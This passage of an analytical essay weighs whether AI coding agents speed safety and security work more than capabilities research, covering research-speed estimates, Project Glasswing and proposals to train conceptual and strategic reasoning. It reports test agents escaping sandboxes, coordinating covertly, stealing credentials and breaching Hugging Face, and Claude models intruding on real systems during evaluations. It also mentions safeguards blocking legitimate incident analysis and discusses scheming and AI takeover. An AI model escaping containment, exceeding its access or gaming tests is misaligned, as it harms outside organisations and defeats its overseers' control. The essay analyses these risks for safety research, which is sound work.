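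Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
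2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no additional computing power, algorithms improve with the square root of labour. Researchers must then work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, researchers need still more help, perhaps enough to make them ten times as fast.

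Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. Under Anthropic's own conversion, staff would have to be about 40 times as productive for progress to double. The multiple they reported rose only from 4 to 12 between March and the autumn, by which time progress had roughly doubled. So METR's estimate fits Redwood Research's and Cotra's conversions better than Anthropic's, to the extent that the self-reports are reliable.

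Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, which is a further reason to think that faster researchers matter a lot. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* supports Kaplan's claim with an outside estimate that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach a given capability.

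Agents mainly speed up work on algorithms, so the larger the role of algorithms, the more agents speed up progress overall. Redwood Research estimates that four times the labour would produce 1.75 times the progress, assuming that about a third of progress comes from larger training runs. If that share were a fifth, the estimate would be about 1.9. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Cotra's assumption that labour alone isn't enough.

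Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research changed during the autumn. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its November filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That threshold requires capabilities to improve at twice their fastest rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible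 cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### Figures from OpenAI and Google

Other developers have published less about how much agents speed up their research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models were writing or helping to write a share of its code similar to Anthropic's 80 per cent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Helping to write code is a looser standard than writing it. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of all new code at Google, but this covers the whole company, not just the researchers at Google DeepMind.

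OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. He was judging what the model can do, and his remark doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's researchers work.

OpenAI has, however, published a measure of its models' progress. It tested how well 13 language models could predict unseen material from its own codebase after pretraining, their initial training on text. The average error on this test is called the pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

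OpenAI's models have probably not been improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out, so progress looks slow in that period and the later speedup looks larger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test material. The data also don't show how much of the speedup agents caused. They are consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic but are weaker evidence for the objection.

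Google DeepMind appears to have published no estimate of how much agents have sped up its capabilities research.

### Comparing safety and capabilities in one organisation

To test premise 4, one would want the speed-ups of safety work and of capabilities research from the same company and the same period. No company appears to have published both. The nearest comparisons are these:

| Kind of evidence | Capabilities research | Safety work | Why one can't divide the figures |
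|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates | About 4 times the output, for all research teams together | Managers of alignment teams would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep AI tools | Different questions, models and dates, and the first figure includes safety staff |
| Anthropic's tests on set tasks | 52 times the speed for a training program, against 4 times for a person | 97 per cent of a performance gap, against 23 per cent for two people | One measures a program's speed, the other how well a model learned |
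| METR's estimate of overall pace at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace | None | Nobody has an agreed measure of safety progress |

The staff estimates are hard to compare. The managers' answers, which Leike reported, imply a gain of at most a third in output per person, far less than a fourfold gain. But the managers answered in late 2025, before Mythos Preview, and they were weighing tools against colleagues. A manager might think AI had doubled everyone's output and still hesitate to lose half the team.

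METR's estimate is more useful because it sets a threshold for the speedup in safety work. If agents have made capabilities progress at Anthropic 1.7 to 2 times as fast, premise 4 requires them to have sped up the company's safety work by more than that. With agents ten times as fast as people, Amdahl's law implies that they would have to do at least 46 to 56 per cent of the safety work. The safety speedup is well below the threshold if the managers' answers are right, but well above it if alignment researchers had the same fourfold gain as the typical respondent in March and their work needs little computing power.

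The second possibility is worth taking seriously because a shortage of computing power may hold back capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. But nobody has shown that agents help safety researchers equally well, and Epoch AI's results suggest that agents remain weakest at the kind of interpretation alignment research often requires.

Some newer measurements come closer to a comparison but still don't provide one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, with separate groups for alignment and recursive self-improvement. It measures how well models do the tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*), so it can't show how much faster a laboratory's staff work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR is finding it harder to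 test models on skills relevant to AI R&D as those skills improve.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing three internal measures: how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose the third partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most inputs to research. These measures could show whether safety work was getting its share of AI labour and chips, but not how much faster the work was going as a result.

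To make the comparison, a company would also have to decide which work counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work because they want a limit on computing power that companies can't evade. That rule could distort a comparison of speed-ups. For example, if a company counted all its model-testing tools as capabilities work, it would exclude some of the programming that agents do best from safety work, and the speed-up ratio would look worse than it was.

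Without running a new experiment, Anthropic could publish a rough comparison of how much its alignment and capabilities researchers gain from AI. Its March poll included people from across its research teams, so it could report the two groups' answers separately. With only 130 respondents, the difference would be imprecise, and both groups might overestimate their gains, but they answered the same question about the same model in the same month.

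## Security work: finding and fixing software flaws

When an agent reports a flaw in a program, people can usually test the claim by running the program and seeing whether it crashes or exposes data it should protect. Finding flaws is therefore much closer to a crisp task than judging whether a powerful model is safe, and it suits coding agents well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to the model's general strength in agentic coding and reasoning, so a company that leads in coding will probably lead in security work too.

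However, a tool that finds flaws for people who repair software will also find them for people who want to break in, whereas a better honesty test is of little use to criminals. So for security work, along with the speed-up ratio, it matters whether defenders or attackers gain more and who gets such tools first.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

Making a flaw harmless takes five steps. Someone finds the flaw, and someone confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers write and release a repair, called a patch, and users install it. By convention, finders keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

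Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to speed up this work. It had decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, but gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

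Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

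The Firefox figures are good evidence that a leading model can find flaws its predecessor misses, although the comparison wasn't controlled, because it used two versions of the browser. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic itself says many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

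The later steps did not speed up nearly as much. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found. It also expected many more patches soon, because most of the reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window.

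The window explains less now. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

As of November, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported findings, compared with 14 per cent in May. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the May figure covered only serious flaws and the November total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an independent check. Still, the expected increase in patches has not outpaced new reports, and users may not have installed the patches that have been released.

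VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the disagreement to two ways of counting. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the higher count of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products, and outsiders can't count those.

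The broader count also gives a better idea of the pace of patching. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded a count of 421 in early September, so it rose by 208 in about two months. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported findings, though some will turn out to be mistakes or too minor to fix.

### Deciding which flaws matter

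Confirming a flaw can require more judgement than running a program. A maintainer has to decide whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code, and whether the program was supposed to be safe against that kind of attack. The outside firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates and judged 94.2 per cent of those to be real. Their count included flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers did not intend to fix.

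Maintainers often rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and maintainers 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described one of low severity, and nine were awaiting assessment. Even in this comparatively clear-cut field, people have to judge whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is before they can decide what to repair.

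Many of those people are volunteers. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that volunteers do most of the checking and patching for software written in JavaScript, a language most websites use. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of these projects, paused its security work for almost three weeks in the autumn so they could rest. Even with the pause, it published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far.

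In October, Anthropic offered maintainers a scanner that they could use to request findings and check them themselves. By then it had also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Leaving the checking to maintainers removes the queue at the security firms but gives the maintainers more work.

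Agents can help with repairs too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. They could work quickly because they were mostly repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so these repairs did not depend on exclusive access to the best model.

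Careful checking may also get more flaws fixed than a better tool for finding them would. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted project that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of those flaws. He credits checking every finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. The sample is small and he is describing his own work, but the difference from 12 per cent is large.

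### HAWK, a weakness found before deployment

Finding a flaw is most useful before anyone depends on the faulty design. HAWK was a scheme for *digital signatures*, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher, not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as large to get the intended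 security, and HAWK would then have lost much of its advantage over competing schemes.

Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing, and they later withdrew HAWK from the competition. No product used the scheme, so nobody had to write a patch or get users to install it. The attack could also be run from start to finish, which made it easy to check. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

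A leading model's contribution to the HAWK result is harder to judge. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later that week. If that person worked independently of Anthropic's announcement, the model brought the discovery forward by perhaps a month or two. That would have been valuable if HAWK had been about to become a standard, but reviewers might well have found the weakness anyway.

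### The defender's head start

A lead can favour defenders if the company with the best model lets them use it first, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. An individual defender would benefit just as much from access to another company's leading model, but only the leader can decide who gets that model and when. This is close to Bostrom's exception for responsible countries, in which a skill that helps both sides is an advantage as long as the right side has it.

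Anthropic has widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In August it let business customers receive the results of code scans by the newer Mythos 5 without using the model directly, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October it set up three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Anthropic explained in the spring that it restricted access because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

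The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model, not when a rival first builds one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release it without safeguards. A model with downloadable weights would be especially hard to control, because its developer can't withdraw it from people who already have a copy.

The plan works only if users install patches before attackers catch up and nobody leaks access in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers get a comparable model nine months after defenders do. After defenders find a flaw, confirming and reporting it takes two months, writing the patch takes half a month (close to Anthropic's average for serious flaws), and installation takes another three months. The total is five and a half months, so a flaw is fixed in time only if defenders find it in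 the first three and a half months. If they find flaws at a steady rate over the nine months, 39 per cent of those flaws will be fixed by the time attackers get their model.

| Assumption | Last month in which a discovery is early enough | Share of discovered flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Head start of nine months | 3.5 | 39% |
| The same, but confirmation and reporting take one month | 4.5 | 50% |
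| Head start of twelve months | 6.5 | 54% |
| Head start of six months | 0.5 | 8% |
| Access leaks after five months | None | 0% |

In this example, saving a month on confirmation helps almost as much as three more months of lead. If reviewers and maintainers can handle twice the work, finding flaws twice as fast leaves the share at 39 per cent, but defenders still benefit because they close twice as many flaws. If reviewers can't keep up, as at Glasswing, most of the additional findings wait in the queue.

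The example also assumes that attackers can do nothing with a patch until they have the best model. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can already turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Users who wait three months to install a patch may therefore be in danger well before the head start ends.

Attackers don't seem to have made much use of Glasswing's findings so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the important flaws in time. The count also leaves out flaws that are still secret.

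A restricted release also does little to slow capabilities research at the company that restricts it. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, shortly before Glasswing's launch, so defenders and capabilities researchers got help from the same model at about the same time. To delay only the capabilities researchers, Anthropic would have needed an internal rule such as a waiting period.

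### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to attack software, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated test environments, but they got out, reached the internet and looked for the answers to their test, as OpenAI (2026) first disclosed on 21 July.

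OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gives a fuller account. Agents that were meant to work separately had set up a shared message board, where they divided up work and passed on stolen credentials. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May, but the managers handling a related security problem in early July did not know about it. They fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had rebuilt the message board. By 12 July they had gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

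None of this improved the agents' test results. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader also required evidence of how they found it. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. As in Vaid's experiments, an impossible task and a shared record of other agents' work made cheating more likely, but here the cheating harmed another company.

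Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, reports that the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed training of its most advanced models and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls.

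The incident also showed a drawback of restricting powerful models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. It helped them reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

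That criticism is partly fair. A head start for chosen defenders doesn't help a victim who isn't among them, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access only after the attack. But vetting defenders faster would address much of the objection without giving attackers the same access. An open model was also good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and the best one couldn't help while its safeguards prevented it.

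### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, they could reach the internet, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

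These cases were milder than OpenAI's. The models did not have to break out of anything, and they used basic methods against poorly protected systems. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that its target was real. In another, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic thinks the pattern is encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

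The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that a wider search found a case Anthropic's first review had also missed, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system in January 2026. The first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, which is a very low rate. But a company with a lead in this skill has to test it often and at full strength, usually before it has finished the safeguards, so even rare failures can harm outsiders.

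### Protecting the models themselves

Glasswing and HAWK concern software and standards for the world at large. Security work also includes protecting a developer's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The theft would immediately end a defender's head start and give the thief a strong coding agent for capabilities research.

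There is little evidence that leading agents make model weights harder to steal. OpenAI says it is using its models to strengthen the protections around its infrastructure and test environments. Its models also found further flaws in the software through which the agents had reached the internet, and OpenAI reported them to the supplier. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts, and it says the projects it has scanned support much of its infrastructure. Repairing common software should therefore make AI companies safer too. But neither company has published a measurement of how much harder its weights have become to steal.

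OpenAI's incident accidentally tested a laboratory's defences, which performed poorly. Agents obtained administrator access to a research cluster before the company stopped them. OpenAI did not report that the agents had copied any weights, but it later tightened access to weights and isolated its test environments further. A company can take those precautions without having the best coding agent. Anthropic's incidents show less about how well it protects its weights, because it ran the tests on separate systems with no access to sensitive internal ones.

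Counting repaired flaws would not settle the question either, because a thief needs only one way in and might use a dishonest employee or a stolen password instead of a software flaw. A company could test its security more directly by hiring an outside team to try to steal dummy weights, letting agents work on the defences, and then having a second team of similar skill try again. If it ran this test once with its best model and once with a publicly available one, it could also learn whether the lead made any difference.

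## Advancing conceptual and strategic reasoning instead of coding

Coding agents help more with work that people can test than with deciding what a result means or whether it is wise to build the next model. Some people who favour differential development therefore want AI to improve first at *conceptual reasoning*, the philosophy-like thinking that people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. Others emphasise *strategic reasoning*, or choosing a course of action in a large and uncertain situation. Both kinds of reasoning consist mostly of fuzzy tasks.

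### Forethought's proposal to limit AI R&D skill

The proposal furthest from the case for a coding lead comes from *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. Governments would limit the most dangerous AI capabilities, permit generally useful ones such as cancer screening, and encourage those that help people handle the risks from other capabilities.

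Forethought considers the most worrying capability to be AI R&D, which includes machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering and chip design. Once AI can do all of this work, progress will probably become extremely fast. People would then have little time between AI that is easy to control and superintelligence that might be very hard to control. A company or country could also turn a small lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals.

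An international project would have a monopoly on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and aim to automate AI R&D or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, but they might need a permit that requires them to accept oversight and agree not to try to improve the automation of AI R&D. Governments could instead ban companies from building the systems reserved for the project, without requiring permits. Forethought considers this option less restrictive but riskier.

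The capabilities to encourage are forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding trades and treaties that benefit all parties, and quickly teaching decision-makers about new developments. Forethought suggests calling them "artificial wisdom". Governments could pay for them with grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments. The benefit of a coding lead depends heavily on who has it, but some of these skills are useful even when a rival has them. If the United States and a rival country both had AI that was good at finding such treaties, both would gain.

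Drawing the boundary would be difficult, as a reader of the note pointed out. Forethought answers that governments can enforce a ban without defining every forbidden capability, as they do with financial fraud. Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could audit each one repeatedly. But an agent that repairs a shop's website can also rewrite a training program. A strict rule would therefore restrict the main product of a company that leads in coding, while a loose one would allow much of what Forethought wants to stop. Forethought itself worries that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things.

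The computing threshold would also need frequent revision. Suppose training a model that can automate AI R&D takes ten times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, companies could train an equally capable model below the threshold about 15 months later. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to inspect more and more companies. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and the note reads best as an argument about which skills should come first.

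The proposal also assumes that AI can become good at the skills it would encourage. For ethics, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even AIs that failed would probably come closer than humans do. One reason for optimism is that an AI could do philosophy by thinking, without laboratories or contact with the physical world. But the estimate has no date, so it gives little reason to expect such AIs before AI R&D is automated.

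### The skills needed for a handoff

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, in their Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs, start from the work that AIs would have to do after a handoff. They say the AIs would need AI R&D skill to build and align their own successors. But they think a handoff also requires skills that companies have less reason to develop.

| Skill | Why a handoff needs it | Commercial incentive to develop it |
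|---|---|---|
| AI R&D | The AIs build and align their successors | Strong |
| Messy conceptual work | People can't check the answers to many of the research questions | Weak where feedback is poor |
| Foresight about safety problems | The AIs must notice dangers before anyone has seen them happen | Weak where feedback is poor |
| Strategic judgement | The AIs decide when to advance capabilities and when to wait | Weak where feedback is poor |
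| Running very long projects | The work could equal decades of human effort | Strong, but perhaps only late |

Greenblatt and Stastny think a reasonable target is to match top human experts at safety research and at judging the situation as a whole. Such experts disagree strongly, but the two think AIs with the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers would probably be good enough. In their view, worse judgement within that range might make the work several times less efficient, but would not greatly increase the danger if the AIs had a moderate amount of time.

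They want the missing skills to arrive early relative to more dangerous ones, so that people can hand off to weaker AIs. Weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming undetected, especially if they are poor at *opaque reasoning*, which is reasoning that people cannot read. An earlier handoff would also give the AIs more time to deal with outside threats, such as a reckless rival. If companies mainly develop AI for AI R&D and a few commercial uses, it might be poor at important safety work until it is extremely capable and therefore more dangerous to trust.

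Their proposals for improving the missing skills are fairly simple:

- Train models on tasks that require difficult judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is very unsure how the world works.
- Build training tasks very close to the safety work itself, even if people have to spend a lot of time grading the answers.
- Collect examples and feedback from human experts, recruiting them at the last minute if necessary, and use extra computing power to get more out of the data.
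- Test which kinds of training improve the desired skill, then do much more of those.

Greenblatt and Stastny expect capabilities to be easier to test than alignment, so they worry less about models that merely learn to pass the test. One of their ideas is to test models on unpublished research from groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A model that reproduces findings that have never been public can't have memorised them.

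Greenblatt and Stastny are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, because success "would clearly accelerate AI progress". In a footnote, they also call the ability to carry out long projects a poor target, although a handoff needs it. Work on that ability now would speed up capabilities research when slower progress might be crucial, without favouring safety. Companies improve much the same skill when they build coding agents that can work alone for days. Greenblatt and Stastny's reasoning therefore supports a lead in judgement much better than a lead in coding.

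### Dai's hope that AIs would advise a pause

AIs that are good at strategy might advise people not to build more powerful ones yet. Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, argues that sufficiently competent AIs may realise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous because they are not good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They could then work with people to bring about a global pause. Dai prefers this to having AIs refuse capabilities research on their own.

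Dai had hoped to make AIs better philosophers, so that aligned AIs could help align their successors, but now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, gets little feedback from reality, but good strategy is easier to define than good philosophy. Developers can also build up to it from smaller strategic problems, which are easier to train on.

The plan suits someone who trusts AIs of roughly human ability but fears the more capable ones that follow. Dai warns that if the roughly human-level AIs are misaligned, better strategic reasoning could help them take over.

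One commenter pointed out that plenty of people already understand why building superintelligence now is unwise, but they can't coordinate the world. AIs will eventually have more influence than those people, but the commenter expected that in most cases the AIs' refusal would succeed only if they took over. Another commenter feared that companies would train AIs to underrate the risks of further progress.

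A third commenter expected AI to get better at strategy as its general ability improved, but thought that building trust in its advice would take deliberate work on auditing and institutions. This seems the most practical of the objections, because a government is unlikely to accept a pause just because a rival's AI recommends one, however good the advice. The government would need a way to check the reasoning, or an adviser that both sides trusted.

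The kind of training matters too. An AI trained to lobby for a pause could just as easily lobby against one, and the companies with the most computing power could run the most copies of it. An AI that is good at judging whether a pause is necessary would favour whichever side is right. Developers could also build tools that improve the judgement of groups of people, as Forethought suggests. This might help a misaligned AI less than making the AI itself a better strategist would.

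### Whether weak reasoning keeps current models safe

Critics also worry that better reasoning would remove a safeguard. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AIs are safe in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. They are already somewhat misaligned, but this weakness does much to keep the misalignment from turning into scheming. A better reasoner might work out that its aims conflict with its developers' and plan around them. If AIs began scheming earlier, people would get a smaller amount of safe help from AIs with narrower tasks.

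The proponents whom williawa answers describe this danger as "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expect conceptual reasoning to speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming.

Their optimism has a plausible basis. To scheme successfully, an AI must hide its reasoning and its actions, and training in philosophy may do little to improve either skill. If the training gives a smaller model the necessary judgement, a company could use that model instead of a larger one that may be better at scheming.

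But this works only if the company stops at the smaller model. If it keeps scaling up until a fixed date, it gets the large model anyway, with better strategic judgement. If it never hands safety work over to the AI, staff will still have to check the AI's output, which limits how much the company can use, and the added risk brings little benefit. Outsiders who publish training data can't decide when a company stops scaling.

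Researchers could test part of the disagreement on models with planted hidden aims, like the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues built for auditing. They could train some of these models on conceptual problems and others on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare how consistently each group pursued its hidden aims. If the models trained on conceptual problems were much more consistent, that would support williawa's fear, although models may pursue planted aims differently from aims that arise in ordinary training.

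### Whether training in philosophy also improves AI R&D

Other critics doubt that anyone can improve conceptual reasoning without also improving AI R&D. Current models are often poor at weighing evidence, thinking about messy concepts and doing tasks without a known right answer. These weaknesses hold back capabilities researchers as well as alignment researchers.

Techniques can also spread between subjects, so a company could take one that outsiders had developed for philosophy and apply it to AI R&D. For example, asking a model to think step by step worked in many subjects and encouraged developers to train models to reason at length, though it had looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers.

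Defenders reply that such cases are exceptions, and that training on one kind of task often improves little else. To limit the spread of techniques, they can produce material tied to a single subject, such as recorded discussions between philosophers or instructions for grading philosophical arguments. One defender compares this to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu but no better at debating it in English.

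Moral philosophy looks easiest to separate from capabilities research. A capabilities researcher mainly needs to predict the effects of changing a training method. Someone deciding how people should treat digital minds also needs to know what matters morally, and getting better at that doesn't necessarily improve predictions about experiments. Forecasting and research strategy overlap more with AI R&D, so this argument covers only part of what Greenblatt and Stastny want to improve.

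Creativity may also develop differently in the two fields. In AI R&D, developers can let a model try a huge number of solutions and reward the rare one that works. In philosophy, nobody can reliably pick out a brilliant answer among a billion, and a grader might reward nonsense that sounds deep. A company that wants more inventive AI research agents would therefore do better to train them directly on AI R&D rather than on philosophy.

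The evidence on transfer is limited and mixed. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on separate mathematics tests. But logic and mathematics are closely related, and both have answers that a computer can check, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to ethics or strategy.

Models also seem not to always apply skills they already have. People building a set of decision-theory problems sometimes saw older Claude models justify an action by claiming that zero is greater than one, but couldn't remember the models making such mistakes in other settings. A few examples might have fixed the problem without teaching the models any new mathematics. This is an anecdote about old models, but it shows how training could improve philosophical work while adding nothing to AI R&D.

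Coding agents' programming skill seems to have carried over to security work, but Epoch AI's tests showed that their research judgement has not improved as quickly as their coding. That counts against waiting for a coding lead to produce such judgement. This evidence doesn't settle whether training in judgement would improve coding.

Transfer may also grow. Greenblatt and Stastny think that by the time AIs are capable enough for a handoff, different kinds of training will very likely improve one another substantially. If so, a technique that affects only how well today's models do philosophy might speed up AI R&D in later ones.

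A controlled experiment could measure how much training a model in conceptual reasoning also improves its AI R&D skills. Researchers would train one copy of a model on philosophical problems and another on the same amount of unrelated text. They would then compare the two on new philosophical problems, on judging alignment arguments and on AI R&D tasks. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the side effect on AI R&D grows with model size. People who want to improve conceptual reasoning would need much the same experiment to find out which training works.

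### Calendar time and trust

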